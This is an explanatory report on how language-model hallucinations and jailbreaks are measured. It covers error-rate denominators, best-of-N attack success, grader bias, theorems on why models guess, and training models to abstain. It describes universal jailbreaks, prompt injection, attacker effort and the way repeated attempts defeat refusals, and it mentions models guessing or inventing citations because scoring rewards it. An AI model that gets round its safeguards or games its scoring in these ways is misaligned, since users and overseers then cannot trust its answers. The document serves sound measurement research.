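# Whether hallucinations and jailbreaks become rarer as language models improve, and what guardrails add

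## What are hallucinations, jailbreaks and guardrails, and how are they measured?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and so do agents, which use a model to carry out tasks such as browsing the web or editing code. These models sometimes state falsehoods as fact, which researchers call hallucination. Users can also sometimes get them to give help that their developers meant them to refuse, which researchers call jailbreaking.

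Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The statements in that text are not labeled true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so the model learns what statements look like and picks up facts along the way. Later training, often called post-training, turns the model into an assistant by rewarding answers that people or other programs rate highly. Safety training is the part of post-training that changes how the model itself responds to harmful requests, mostly by teaching it to refuse them.

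A guardrail sits outside the model and can check and block requests or answers. It is usually a classifier, a second and typically smaller model that sorts text into allowed and blocked. To interpret test results, readers need to know whether the testers attacked the model, the guardrail or both. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, ran on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in the product.

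### False, or merely unsupported

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The simplest kind is a false claim about the world. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title, and none gave the right year.

The other kind of hallucination is a claim that the supplied material does not support. For example, a user pastes in a contract and asks for a summary, and the summary includes a clause that the contract does not contain. Basing an answer on supplied documents or search results, rather than on what the model learned in training, is called grounding. A grounded answer is not always true, because a summary may repeat a mistake in the contract. A summary may also add a true fact that appears nowhere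 in the contract, which makes it unsupported but not false. A model's record on general knowledge questions is therefore weak evidence of how closely its summaries follow their sources.

The words "presents as fact" also affect which errors count as hallucinations. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) want to keep the term for confident errors and would treat an appropriately hedged wrong answer as a hypothesis that the user can check. If a model answers "probably 1987, but I'm not sure" and the year was 1988, they would call that an error but not a hallucination. Most tests of factual knowledge classify answers only as right, wrong or abstentions (the model says that it does not know), and a hedged wrong answer fits none of these categories well.

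### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. A narrow jailbreak works on a single request or a few similar ones, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. A universal jailbreak is far more useful to someone whose project involves dozens of follow-up questions, because they don't have to work around a new refusal for each one.

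Testers define a "universal" jailbreak differently. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for jailbreaks that work across a range of malicious requests and draw out answers nearly as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would give. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests for the research organisation FAR.AI, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five domains, such as explosives or cyberattacks. A jailbreak that worked only for explosives would therefore count. Totals of universal jailbreaks from different testers can't be compared without checking the definitions.

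Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent reads while working on a task. The user is usually the victim, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak.

### Averages and worst cases

People who ask a chatbot about tax rules or train times are not trying to make it fail, but they care how often it does. The natural measure of hallucination is therefore its average rate over ordinary use. If that rate halves, users encounter half as many falsehoods.

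Jailbreak testing, by contrast, has to account for a user who is trying to make the model fail. A model might refuse 999 of 1,000 hostile prompts and still be vulnerable, because an attacker needs only one that works and can then reuse it or post it online. Testers therefore need to know whether a determined search finds such a prompt and how much work the search takes. The average over all hostile prompts matters little, since it can improve a great deal while the model's worst case stays the same.

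The division is not exact. Many hallucination tests use deliberately obscure questions, and a single invented precedent can harm a lawyer who files it, even if the model is accurate on average. But the two problems call for different evidence, and much confusion about whether models are "getting safer" comes from mistaking one kind of measurement for the other.

### A share of what?

Even a simple hallucination rate depends on what the tester divides the wrong answers by. Suppose two models each get the same 100 factual questions. Model A knows the answers to 50, guesses wrongly on 40 and abstains on 10. Model B knows 80, guesses wrongly on 16 and abstains on 4. Divided by all the questions, the rate is 40% for Model A and 16% for Model B. Divided by only the questions each model doesn't know, it is 80% for both.

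| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 16 |
| Abstentions | 10 | 4 |
| Overall error rate (wrong ÷ all questions) | 40% | 16% |
| Guess rate (wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly) | 80% | 80% |
| Share right when the model answers | 56% | 83% |

Hallucination has become rarer by the overall error rate, which fell by more than half, but not by the guess rate. Both models still make up an answer to four in five of the questions they can't answer correctly. Both descriptions are correct, because Model B can answer more questions and so has fewer occasions to guess. The two measures can even move in opposite directions. A third model that answered 95 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the other five would have a guess rate of 100% and an overall error rate of 5%.

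The overall error rate is closer to what a user experiences, provided that the test questions resemble the user's own. The guess rate is closer to a measure of whether the model abstains when it can't answer correctly, but its denominator changes with the model. Model A's guess rate covers 50 questions and Model B's covers only 20, probably the hardest ones, so the two rates don't compare the models on the same questions.

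Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, doesn't show how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. OpenAI gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its older o4-mini model got 24% right, slightly more than the 22% for the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got 75% wrong, while the newer model abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong. Their guess rates, the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, were about 99% and 33%. Error rates should be reported alongside accuracy, because a model can avoid all errors by abstaining on every question.

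The best-known use of the guess rate comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which calls it the "hallucination rate". *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines it as wrong answers divided by the sum of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. Partly correct answers are accurate but not precise enough, such as "25" when the question asks for one decimal place and the answer is 24.8. They count in the denominator but not the numerator, so a model that is vague but roughly right gets a slightly lower rate than if those answers counted as wrong. The test also tells every model to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Without that instruction, the same models might guess more. The questions are deliberately hard (no model got more than 39% right at the test's launch), which gives models many opportunities to guess,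 and the rate is not the share of everyday chatbot answers that are false.

For long answers, a tester can count the share of individual claims that are false or the share of answers that contain at least one falsehood. Kalai and colleagues use the second measure in their mathematical analysis, treating an output as an error if it contains one or more plausible falsehoods, and OpenAI reports a "response-level" rate of the same kind. The two rates can differ widely. If an answer makes 20 claims and each has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, about 33% of answers contain an error. If a newer model halves the error rate per claim to 1% but writes answers twice as long, the share of answers with an error stays at about 33%. In practice, errors tend to cluster because one wrong premise can lead to several wrong details, so fewer answers are affected than this arithmetic suggests.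 Even so, per-claim and per-answer rates should never appear on the same chart.

### Many tries at the same lock

The usual headline figure for jailbreaks is the attack success rate. Unfortunately the term covers two things: the share of single attempts that produce the forbidden help, and the share of forbidden requests that an attacker gets answered within a set number of attempts. The second can be vastly higher than the first. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

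1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker fails all *k* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, and the chance of at least one success is 1 minus that. A model that resists 99% of attempts therefore has about a 63% chance of giving way at least once in 100 attempts.

Researchers have compared success rates based on one try per request with rates based on many tries, as if they measured the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which a new attack method had a success rate of 89% and an established method 31% against the same model. The new method was given 392 tries at each request, while the established one was given only one. With 392 tries, an attack that works only 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 98% of cases. The published gap may therefore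 reflect a better method or only the number of tries.

The formula is a useful warning, but its assumptions rarely hold. One is that every request has the same chance of success. If each request has a 1% chance, a hundred attempts at each will get answers to about 63% of them, as above. But the average is also 1% if one request in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do, and then a hundred attempts at each still get answers to only 1% of requests. For a given average, any variation between requests makes the success rate over many attempts lower than the formula predicts, because the easy requests succeed early and further attempts at them add nothing.

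Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) account for this spread in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They model how the chance of success varies between requests with a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The share of requests on which the attacker succeeds within *N* attempts is then roughly 1 − *C* × *N*^(−α), where *C* is a constant that depends on α and β. When α is small, many requests have almost no chance of success, so this share rises slowly with more attempts. For example, α = 0.1 and β = 9.9 again give an average of 1% per attempt. After 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded on about a fifth of requests, and after 1,000 on about 37%, compared with practically 100% under the simple formula.

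Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. Their average error was within two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler baseline. They also found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth. Readers of single-attempt results may therefore misjudge which attack is more dangerous.

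People also break the assumption that attempts are independent. An adaptive attacker sees how a defence responds and changes approach, so the fiftieth attempt may be much better than the first. But a company may notice fifty hostile prompts from one account and ban it, which prevents further attempts from that account. OpenAI tests with automated attackers that adjust their strategy over a conversation, which accounts for learning but not for bans. For a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all *n*. This standard is much stricter than an average refusal rate, and much closer to measuring whether a persistent attacker will eventually succeed.

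### Measuring effort instead

Since a patient attacker often succeeds eventually, some testers measure how long it takes. AISI records the time a skilled attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak, which has ranged from ten minutes to more than seven hours. This measure covers the model and its guardrails together and allows the attacker to adapt. It also distinguishes between systems that have all been broken, which a pass-or-fail result can't do.

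The time an expert takes to find a jailbreak is also a rough measure. A single expert's time is a sample of one, and another expert might have had the right idea immediately or never. If the attacker already knows of a public flaw, the time depends more on how quickly the developer fixes known flaws than on how hard it is to find new ones. The figure also covers only the first person to find a jailbreak, and anyone who copies a published one needs almost no time or effort. AISI warns that the figure measures the model's compliance and doesn't show that the information was accurate or that a novice could use it.

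Another measure is the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak, which Timm and colleagues estimate for automated random search. When the search finds none, they can give only a lower bound, and the true cost might be far higher. They left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, so a real attacker might also pay less. The searcher's expertise makes a large difference. In their tests on xAI's Grok 4.5, 1,000 randomly assembled candidates yielded 63 universal jailbreaks, while 500 assembled by experts yielded 385.

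### Test sets with a memory

The source of the test questions can determine the result in advance. Developers like to collect the cases on which their current model fails, because these are the cases to fix. If they also use the collection to compare that model with its successor, the comparison favors the successor, because the cases were chosen from the current model's failures.

Suppose an old model and a new one are equally good. Each fails on 10% of prompts, but on different ones, more or less at random. Testers collect the prompts the old model failed on and run both models on them. The old model fails on nearly all of them, because they were chosen for that reason, and the new one fails on about 10%. This looks like a tenfold improvement even though the new model is no better.

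Real test sets are less extreme but biased in the same direction. The fixed jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra consist of prompts that attacking programs wrote to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says that lower scores for those models are expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacking program that played no part in Astra's training. This guards against Astra having practised on the test, but the selection bias remains because the prompts still targeted older models. OpenAI's hallucination test similarly uses conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI cautions that error rates on such material are much higher than in everyday use. The test also favours the new model over an old one to the extent that the questions came from the old model's own mistakes.

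Independent benchmarks can also be biased by how their questions are selected. Jackson and colleagues tested candidate questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was difficult enough, which skews it towards questions that the models of 2025 could not answer correctly. The cleanest remedy is to write new questions and not use any model to select them. For jailbreaks, testers can instead run an adaptive attacker against each model separately, so that every model faces attacks tailored to it.

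Some test sets have a cruder defect in that they label acceptable requests as forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 "harmful" prompts from a large comparison of jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues. One was a question about how the paid subscription model of adult websites works. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's rules, seven were borderline and two were plainly fine. A model that answers an acceptable prompt is behaving properly, but the test counts it as jailbroken.

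### Who marks the answers

Tests now produce far more answers than people can read, so another language model usually does the grading. For jailbreaks this grader decides whether an answer really contained forbidden help, and its mistakes feed straight into the result. Chouldechova and colleagues set out the arithmetic. Let *a* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the grader catches, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is then, on average,

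*t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

In their example, two systems are equally safe, each with a true rate of 50%, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, the grader catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless answers, so the measured rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The second system looks clearly safer, but only because the grader makes different errors on it. Reporting the grader's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is the same for both systems.

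Repeated attempts make this worse, because testers commonly count a request as answered if the grader flags any one of the model's responses. Suppose a model never gives harmful help, but the grader wrongly flags 1% of its answers. After 100 tries per request, the measured jailbreak success rate would be 63%, by the same formula as before.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated graders with human labels on 6,642 answers to harmful requests and found them barely better than chance on average. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate fell to last place once the researchers corrected for wrongly flagged answers. The study measured the graders' performance on doubtful cases, not on everything a model might write. To save effort, people labelled only answers that another grader had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the straightforward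 refusals that any grader gets right. The four models under attack were also fairly small, with openly downloadable weights, and none of the graders was a leading model of 2026. The human labellers marked willingness to comply, so a recipe that would never work could still count as harmful.

Short factual answers are easier to grade than long ones, because there is little room for dispute over whether, for example, a date matches the one on the answer sheet. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) used two graders, built on models from different companies, to mark the same 4,160 short answers, and the graders agreed on 98.2% of them. Some of those shared grades could still be wrong, since both graders could make the same mistake.

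*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that, on 200 individual claims from longer texts, two graduate students agreed with each other 73% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with each student about 77% of the time. The grader did as well as a person by this measure. Because graders disagree this often, a difference of two or three points between models on a claim-level test is weak evidence that one hallucinates less than the other.

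## Why do language models state falsehoods, and can training stop it?

Some of the falsehoods that language models produce come from their training text. But Kalai and colleagues argue that a model trained on error-free text would still make things up, and that later training does little to discourage this. The first claim is a theorem about pretraining, while the second is an argument about how developers score their models and has less evidence to support it.

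### Why error-free text still leads to errors

Writing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, because a model that could do this could also be used to judge any statement, by checking whether the model might have written it. So a language model will make errors where validity is hard to judge.

To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, *V*, and errors, *E*. The training text comes from a distribution *p* that contains no errors. Pretraining produces a model *p̂*, which gives each text *x* a probability *p̂*(*x*). They then use the model as a classifier in a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items are valid texts drawn from *p*, and half are errors drawn evenly from *E*. The model counts as classifying a text as valid if *p̂*(*x*) is greater than 1/|*E*|, where |*E*|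 is the number of errors, and as an error otherwise. The theorem is

err ≥ 2 × err<sub>iiv</sub> − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own output that consists of errors.
- err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model misclassifies.
- |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid texts per error. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
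- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between two probabilities for the texts above the threshold: the total that the model gives them and the total that they have in *p*.

The factor of 2 comes from how the test is built. Each error above the threshold makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test but more than 1/|*E*| of the model's output, so its share of the output is more than twice its share of the test. The valid texts that the model fails to recognize fall below the threshold. A calibrated model gives the texts below the threshold about as much total probability as *p* does. But it gives each valid text there at most 1/|*E*|, so the valid texts together get at most |*V*|/|*E*|, and the rest must go to errors.

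For example, suppose *p* consists of statements of 100 people's birthdays, all equally common, and the model's training sample included only 60 of them. There are 100 valid statements and 36,400 wrong ones. The model learns the 60 birthdays and, for each of the other 40 people, spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Each statement about those 40 people then has a probability just below the threshold, so the model classifies them all as errors, including the 40 true ones. Those 40 make up 20% of the test, so err<sub>iiv</sub> is 20%. The 60 learned statements make up 60% of both *p* and the model's output, so δ is zero. By the theorem, the error rate must be at least 2 × 20% − 0.3%, or 39.7%. The actual rate is 39.9%, because the model picks one of the 40 unknown people 40% of the time and gets the date right once in 365.

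The theorem holds for any model, whatever its architecture, but it is only informative when δ is small. Pretraining tends to make it small. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, penalizes a model for giving real text a low probability. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little probability in total, scaling their probabilities down or up would reduce the penalty, and δ is exactly the slope of that reduction. Once training has settled at a minimum, the slope is close to zero, and so is δ.

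### Facts that appear only once

For arbitrary facts, where no pattern connects the question to the answer, Kalai and colleagues derive a more concrete bound. It depends on the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E<sub>c</sub>*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

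where min|*E<sub>c</sub>*| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays). They summarize this as a rule of thumb: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The corrections can matter, though. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 19% for a billion training examples but only about 8% for a million.

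A model may well retain facts that appear only once in its training data. The number of such facts helps estimate how much the data leaves out, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, about a fifth of future sightings will probably be of new species. Hallucination should therefore be rare for country capitals, which appear often, and common for dates that appear in a single obituary.

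This account does not explain invented book and article references well. Most publications appear in several places, such as the author's web page and other papers' reference lists, so few should be singletons. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues acknowledge this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of the paper, published in *Nature* in April 2026. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) offers a mathematical account of how a model with limited memory can wrongly recall a fact that was in its training data.

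Other errors arise because a model is too weak to learn a pattern that does exist. The standard models of the 1980s predicted each word from the previous two, so after "was completely out of" they couldn't predict whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, as modern models can. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counted them correctly. Better models can remove errors like these, but reasoning can't supply a birthday that was missing from the training data.

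### Why later training rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a probability *q* of being right therefore scores *q* points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so guessing is better however small *q* is. For example, a model that guesses a person's birthday at random will be right about once in 365 tries. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and versions of a model, so they end up selecting for guessing.

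"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses another model to grade answers on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest that an answer that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4 points and a fair answer with factual errors should get 5 or 6, so "I don't know" could score lower than an answer with errors.

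Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*), where the tester chooses *t* between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero when *q*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *q*)*t*, which simplifies to *q* > *t*, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The 2025 version gives it as 2, a misprint that would lower the threshold to two thirds. With an 80% chance of being right, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. With a 70% chance it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain.

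School exams have long used penalties like this. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state the penalty, an approach they call an open rubric, and that the main benchmarks adopt such penalties, since developers can ignore a few specialist hallucination tests. A stated penalty also makes comparisons fairer. On SimpleQA, o4-mini beat the newer GPT-5-mini on accuracy only because GPT-5-mini was more cautious. When Kalai and colleagues reran the test and told the models there was no penalty for wrong answers, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

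### Would better scoring change anything?

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues test whether the scoring rule would change a developer's decision. They had four leading models answer each of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice. Each model then compared its two answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. The table gives percentages of all questions before and after adding this check. The percentage of wrong answers is calculated as the model's accuracy minus its score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

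| Model | Right | Wrong | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 99 → 70 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 93 → 56 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 96 → 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 67 → 54 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. If each wrong answer loses a point, the check improves all four scores, and GPT-5's rises from 5 to 28 points per 100 questions.

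Stating the penalty in the question helped even without the check. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 2 to 22 points per 100 questions. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models were still too confident without the check, and scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining on every question. The paper also reports that the check helps when wrong answers carry no penalty, but for that case it replaced the check with a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers.

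None of this shows that adopting the new scoring would make a model hallucinate less. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 paper names both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but doesn't separate their effects experimentally. Benchmarks may not be the only bad incentive, either. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many users preferred confident falsehoods to an admission of ignorance. If so, training on user ratings may reward guessing regardless of how benchmarks are scored.

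### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues write in OpenAI's summary of their paper that hallucinations are not inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain." For example, a program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. They reject the common reading of this line of work as proof that language models will always hallucinate.

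In the birthday example, suppose the model says "I don't know" 40% of the time instead of inventing dates for the 40 unknown people. It now makes no errors, but "I don't know" makes up 40% of its output and none of *p*, so δ rises to 40% and the bound falls below zero. The theorem therefore rules out a model that is well calibrated in this sense, lacks many facts and makes no errors. It sets no minimum error rate for a finished chatbot, because post-training can move the model away from calibration. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

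Other proofs that hallucination is inevitable also depend on how they define it. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training text can produce. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) proves less than its title suggests. Its theorem establishes that, under certain conditions, a model's output is more confident than its components justify, but that output can still be correct.

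Other proofs come from the theory of computation. No program can correctly answer yes or no to every question about whether some other program will eventually stop, so a system that has to answer all such questions will get some wrong. Imamura considers systems that may abstain. Such a system can avoid every error by never answering, but there is a limit to how much it can answer without error. If a formal theory of arithmetic is consistent and rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no program that always gives a response can answer yes to every statement the theory proves and no to every statement it refutes. A program can do this for simpler theories, such as arithmetic with only addition. These worst-case results have little bearing on whether a chatbot invents a birthday, and Imamura notes that they don't estimate how often real models hallucinate.

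### Limited memory and the limits of abstention

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, raise a more serious difficulty. To abstain at the right times, a model has to distinguish the facts it has learned from other plausible claims, and that takes memory. Their assumptions favor the model. The training data is perfect, the model may reject any claim, and every claim outside the training facts counts as false, so the model never has to guess about unseen facts.

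They prove that when memory is short, the best strategy under the standard loss is to give every fact the same high confidence, and to give that same confidence to a fraction *q* of the false claims, rather than to forget some facts or be a little unsure of everything. This requires log<sub>2</sub>(1/*q*) bits of memory per fact. With 5 bits per fact, 1 false claim in 32 gets the same confidence as the facts, and with 10 bits about 1 in 1,000 does. Any confidence threshold that excludes those false claims therefore excludes the facts too. For other strategies, a stricter threshold can reduce false claims, but it also rejects more true ones unless the model uses more memory.

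Guo and Li checked this on tiny models that learned to recognize 15,145 random strings of letters. As predicted, the models gave some false strings the same high scores as the true ones. Guo and Li also fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter model on 10,000 facts at a time, either random ID numbers or real book numbers (ISBNs). Judging by its answers, the model used 14% to 22% more memory than the theoretical minimum for its error rates.

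This result qualifies the reply that a model can always abstain, because a model that relies on its own memory can't avoid every falsehood without also rejecting things it has learned. The result concerns facts without any pattern and false claims chosen at random, so it doesn't predict error rates on the questions people ask. It implies that hallucination can fall a lot, since each extra bit of memory per fact halves *q*. A model that can look facts up is also no longer limited by its own memory.

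Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, blame false answers on the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. In their view, a transformer only continues text and has no representation of what it knows, so it can't choose to withhold an answer. They propose an external checker that compares each claim with a structured database and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails. They report that such a checker prevented all false answers in their earlier experiments, but it can only do so for subjects the database covers. Their argument about the architecture is also weaker than it sounds, because "I don't know" is a continuation like any other and training can make it more likely. Ackermann and Emanuilov grant this but regard it as one more learned pattern. That pattern still helps users if it appears on the questions the model would otherwise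 get wrong.

### Training models to abstain

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing the reward in reinforcement learning. A right answer earned +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward of +1 for right answers and −1 for everything else, including abstentions. The training method samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, they all get the same score under the second reward and the model learns nothing from that group, while under the first reward the abstentions score higher and are reinforced. When a group also contains a right answer, that answer scores highest, and the models abstained less on such questions during training.

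They also tried R-Tuning, which uses fixed labels. They asked the model each training question 256 times, and if it never answered correctly, they trained it to answer "I don't know". The table shows averages over four sets of factual questions, answered without access to documents, as percentages of all questions.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
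| Llama, no credit for abstaining | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama, R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| Llama, TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no extra training | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Qwen, no credit for abstaining | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen, R-Tuning | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
| Qwen, TruthRL | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

As Kalai and colleagues would predict, both models almost stopped abstaining when trained with the reward that gave no credit for it, and both gave more wrong answers than before training. With TruthRL, Llama gave about a third as many wrong answers as it did with that reward, while its right answers fell from 36.7% to 31.0% of all questions. It answered only about half of the questions, but 60% of its answers were right, compared with 37% with the other reward, so it abstained mostly on questions that it would have got wrong. With R-Tuning, Llama abstained about as often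 as with TruthRL but gave far fewer right answers, so its abstentions were less well targeted.

The loss of right answers was greater on hard questions. On MuSiQue, where each question requires combining several facts, Llama's right answers halved, from 16.4% to 8.2%, while its wrong answers fell from 83.6% to 16.0%. Both models are small by 2026 standards, and a correct abstention is easiest to define for short factual questions.

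Wei and colleagues' reward is the penalty scheme with *t* = 0.5, since a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. The trained Llama answers far too often for someone who needs answers to be at least 75% likely to be right. With the matching penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, it would score 31.0 − 3 × 20.5, or −30.5 points per 100 questions. A developer can change how readily a model answers by changing the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers substantially without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

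*KARL* (2026) found that the same +1, 0, −1 reward can also make a model abstain too much early in training. Once every sampled answer to a question is "I don't know", they all earn the same reward, so the model has nothing to learn from and never starts answering again.

Another option is to let the model answer but train it to state its confidence. A well-calibrated model can still state many falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error. Its warnings would only protect users who read them.

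## Do larger models hallucinate less?

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. An "8B" model has 8 billion parameters. Larger models hallucinate less about things their training text covers, because they retain more of it. Increasing size does much less to help them detect that a question has no answer, for example because it is about a software package that nobody has published.

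To measure the effect of size, researchers need models that differ in little else. A developer's largest model is often newer than the small models it is compared with, and may have had better data and more careful post-training. The best evidence therefore comes from model families, in which one developer trains several sizes in much the same way. Training can still vary within a family, so a sudden change in the hallucination rate at one size may have another cause.

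### Why early tests favored small models

The best-known early result, from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), was that the largest models were generally the least truthful. *TruthfulQA* tested models on 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", and the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

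Lin and colleagues call false answers that models learn from human writing imitative falsehoods. People often write that broken mirrors bring bad luck, so a model that predicts human writing better is more likely to repeat it. Larger models did better on control questions that had the same form but didn't involve a misconception, which supports this explanation.

The scoring also helped small models. It counted any answer that avoided a false statement as truthful, including "No comment", and the larger models gave more informative answers. Lin and colleagues also tested their first batch of questions on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped those it consistently got right, which biased the test against that model. This selection bias doesn't explain the GPT-Neo/J result, because they didn't use that family to select questions.

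The pattern has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reports that the highest scorers are now often the most capable models. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) compared models of neighboring sizes in 14 families. Among small models, those with better reasoning scores did worse on TruthfulQA, but above a certain size the two scores rose together. That size varied 60-fold between families. In some families trained on carefully selected text, even the smallest models tested were above it.

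A second well-known paper is "Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable", by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2024. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, summarizes it as finding that larger models grow more capable yet give confident wrong answers. This can happen when a model learns more but also stops declining to answer, though later results show that larger models can keep declining.

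### Larger models remember more

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the answers with an automated verification service. The prompt demanded only a list, so the test mostly measured what the models remembered rather than how readily they abstained. The service fully verified 30% of the references from Llama's 8B model, 63% from its 70B model and 72% from its 405B model. The share it could not verify at all fell from 42% to 18% to 13%. The remaining references were mostly real papers with a wrong detail, such as the year or a co-author. A 1B Llama model gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book with different publication years.

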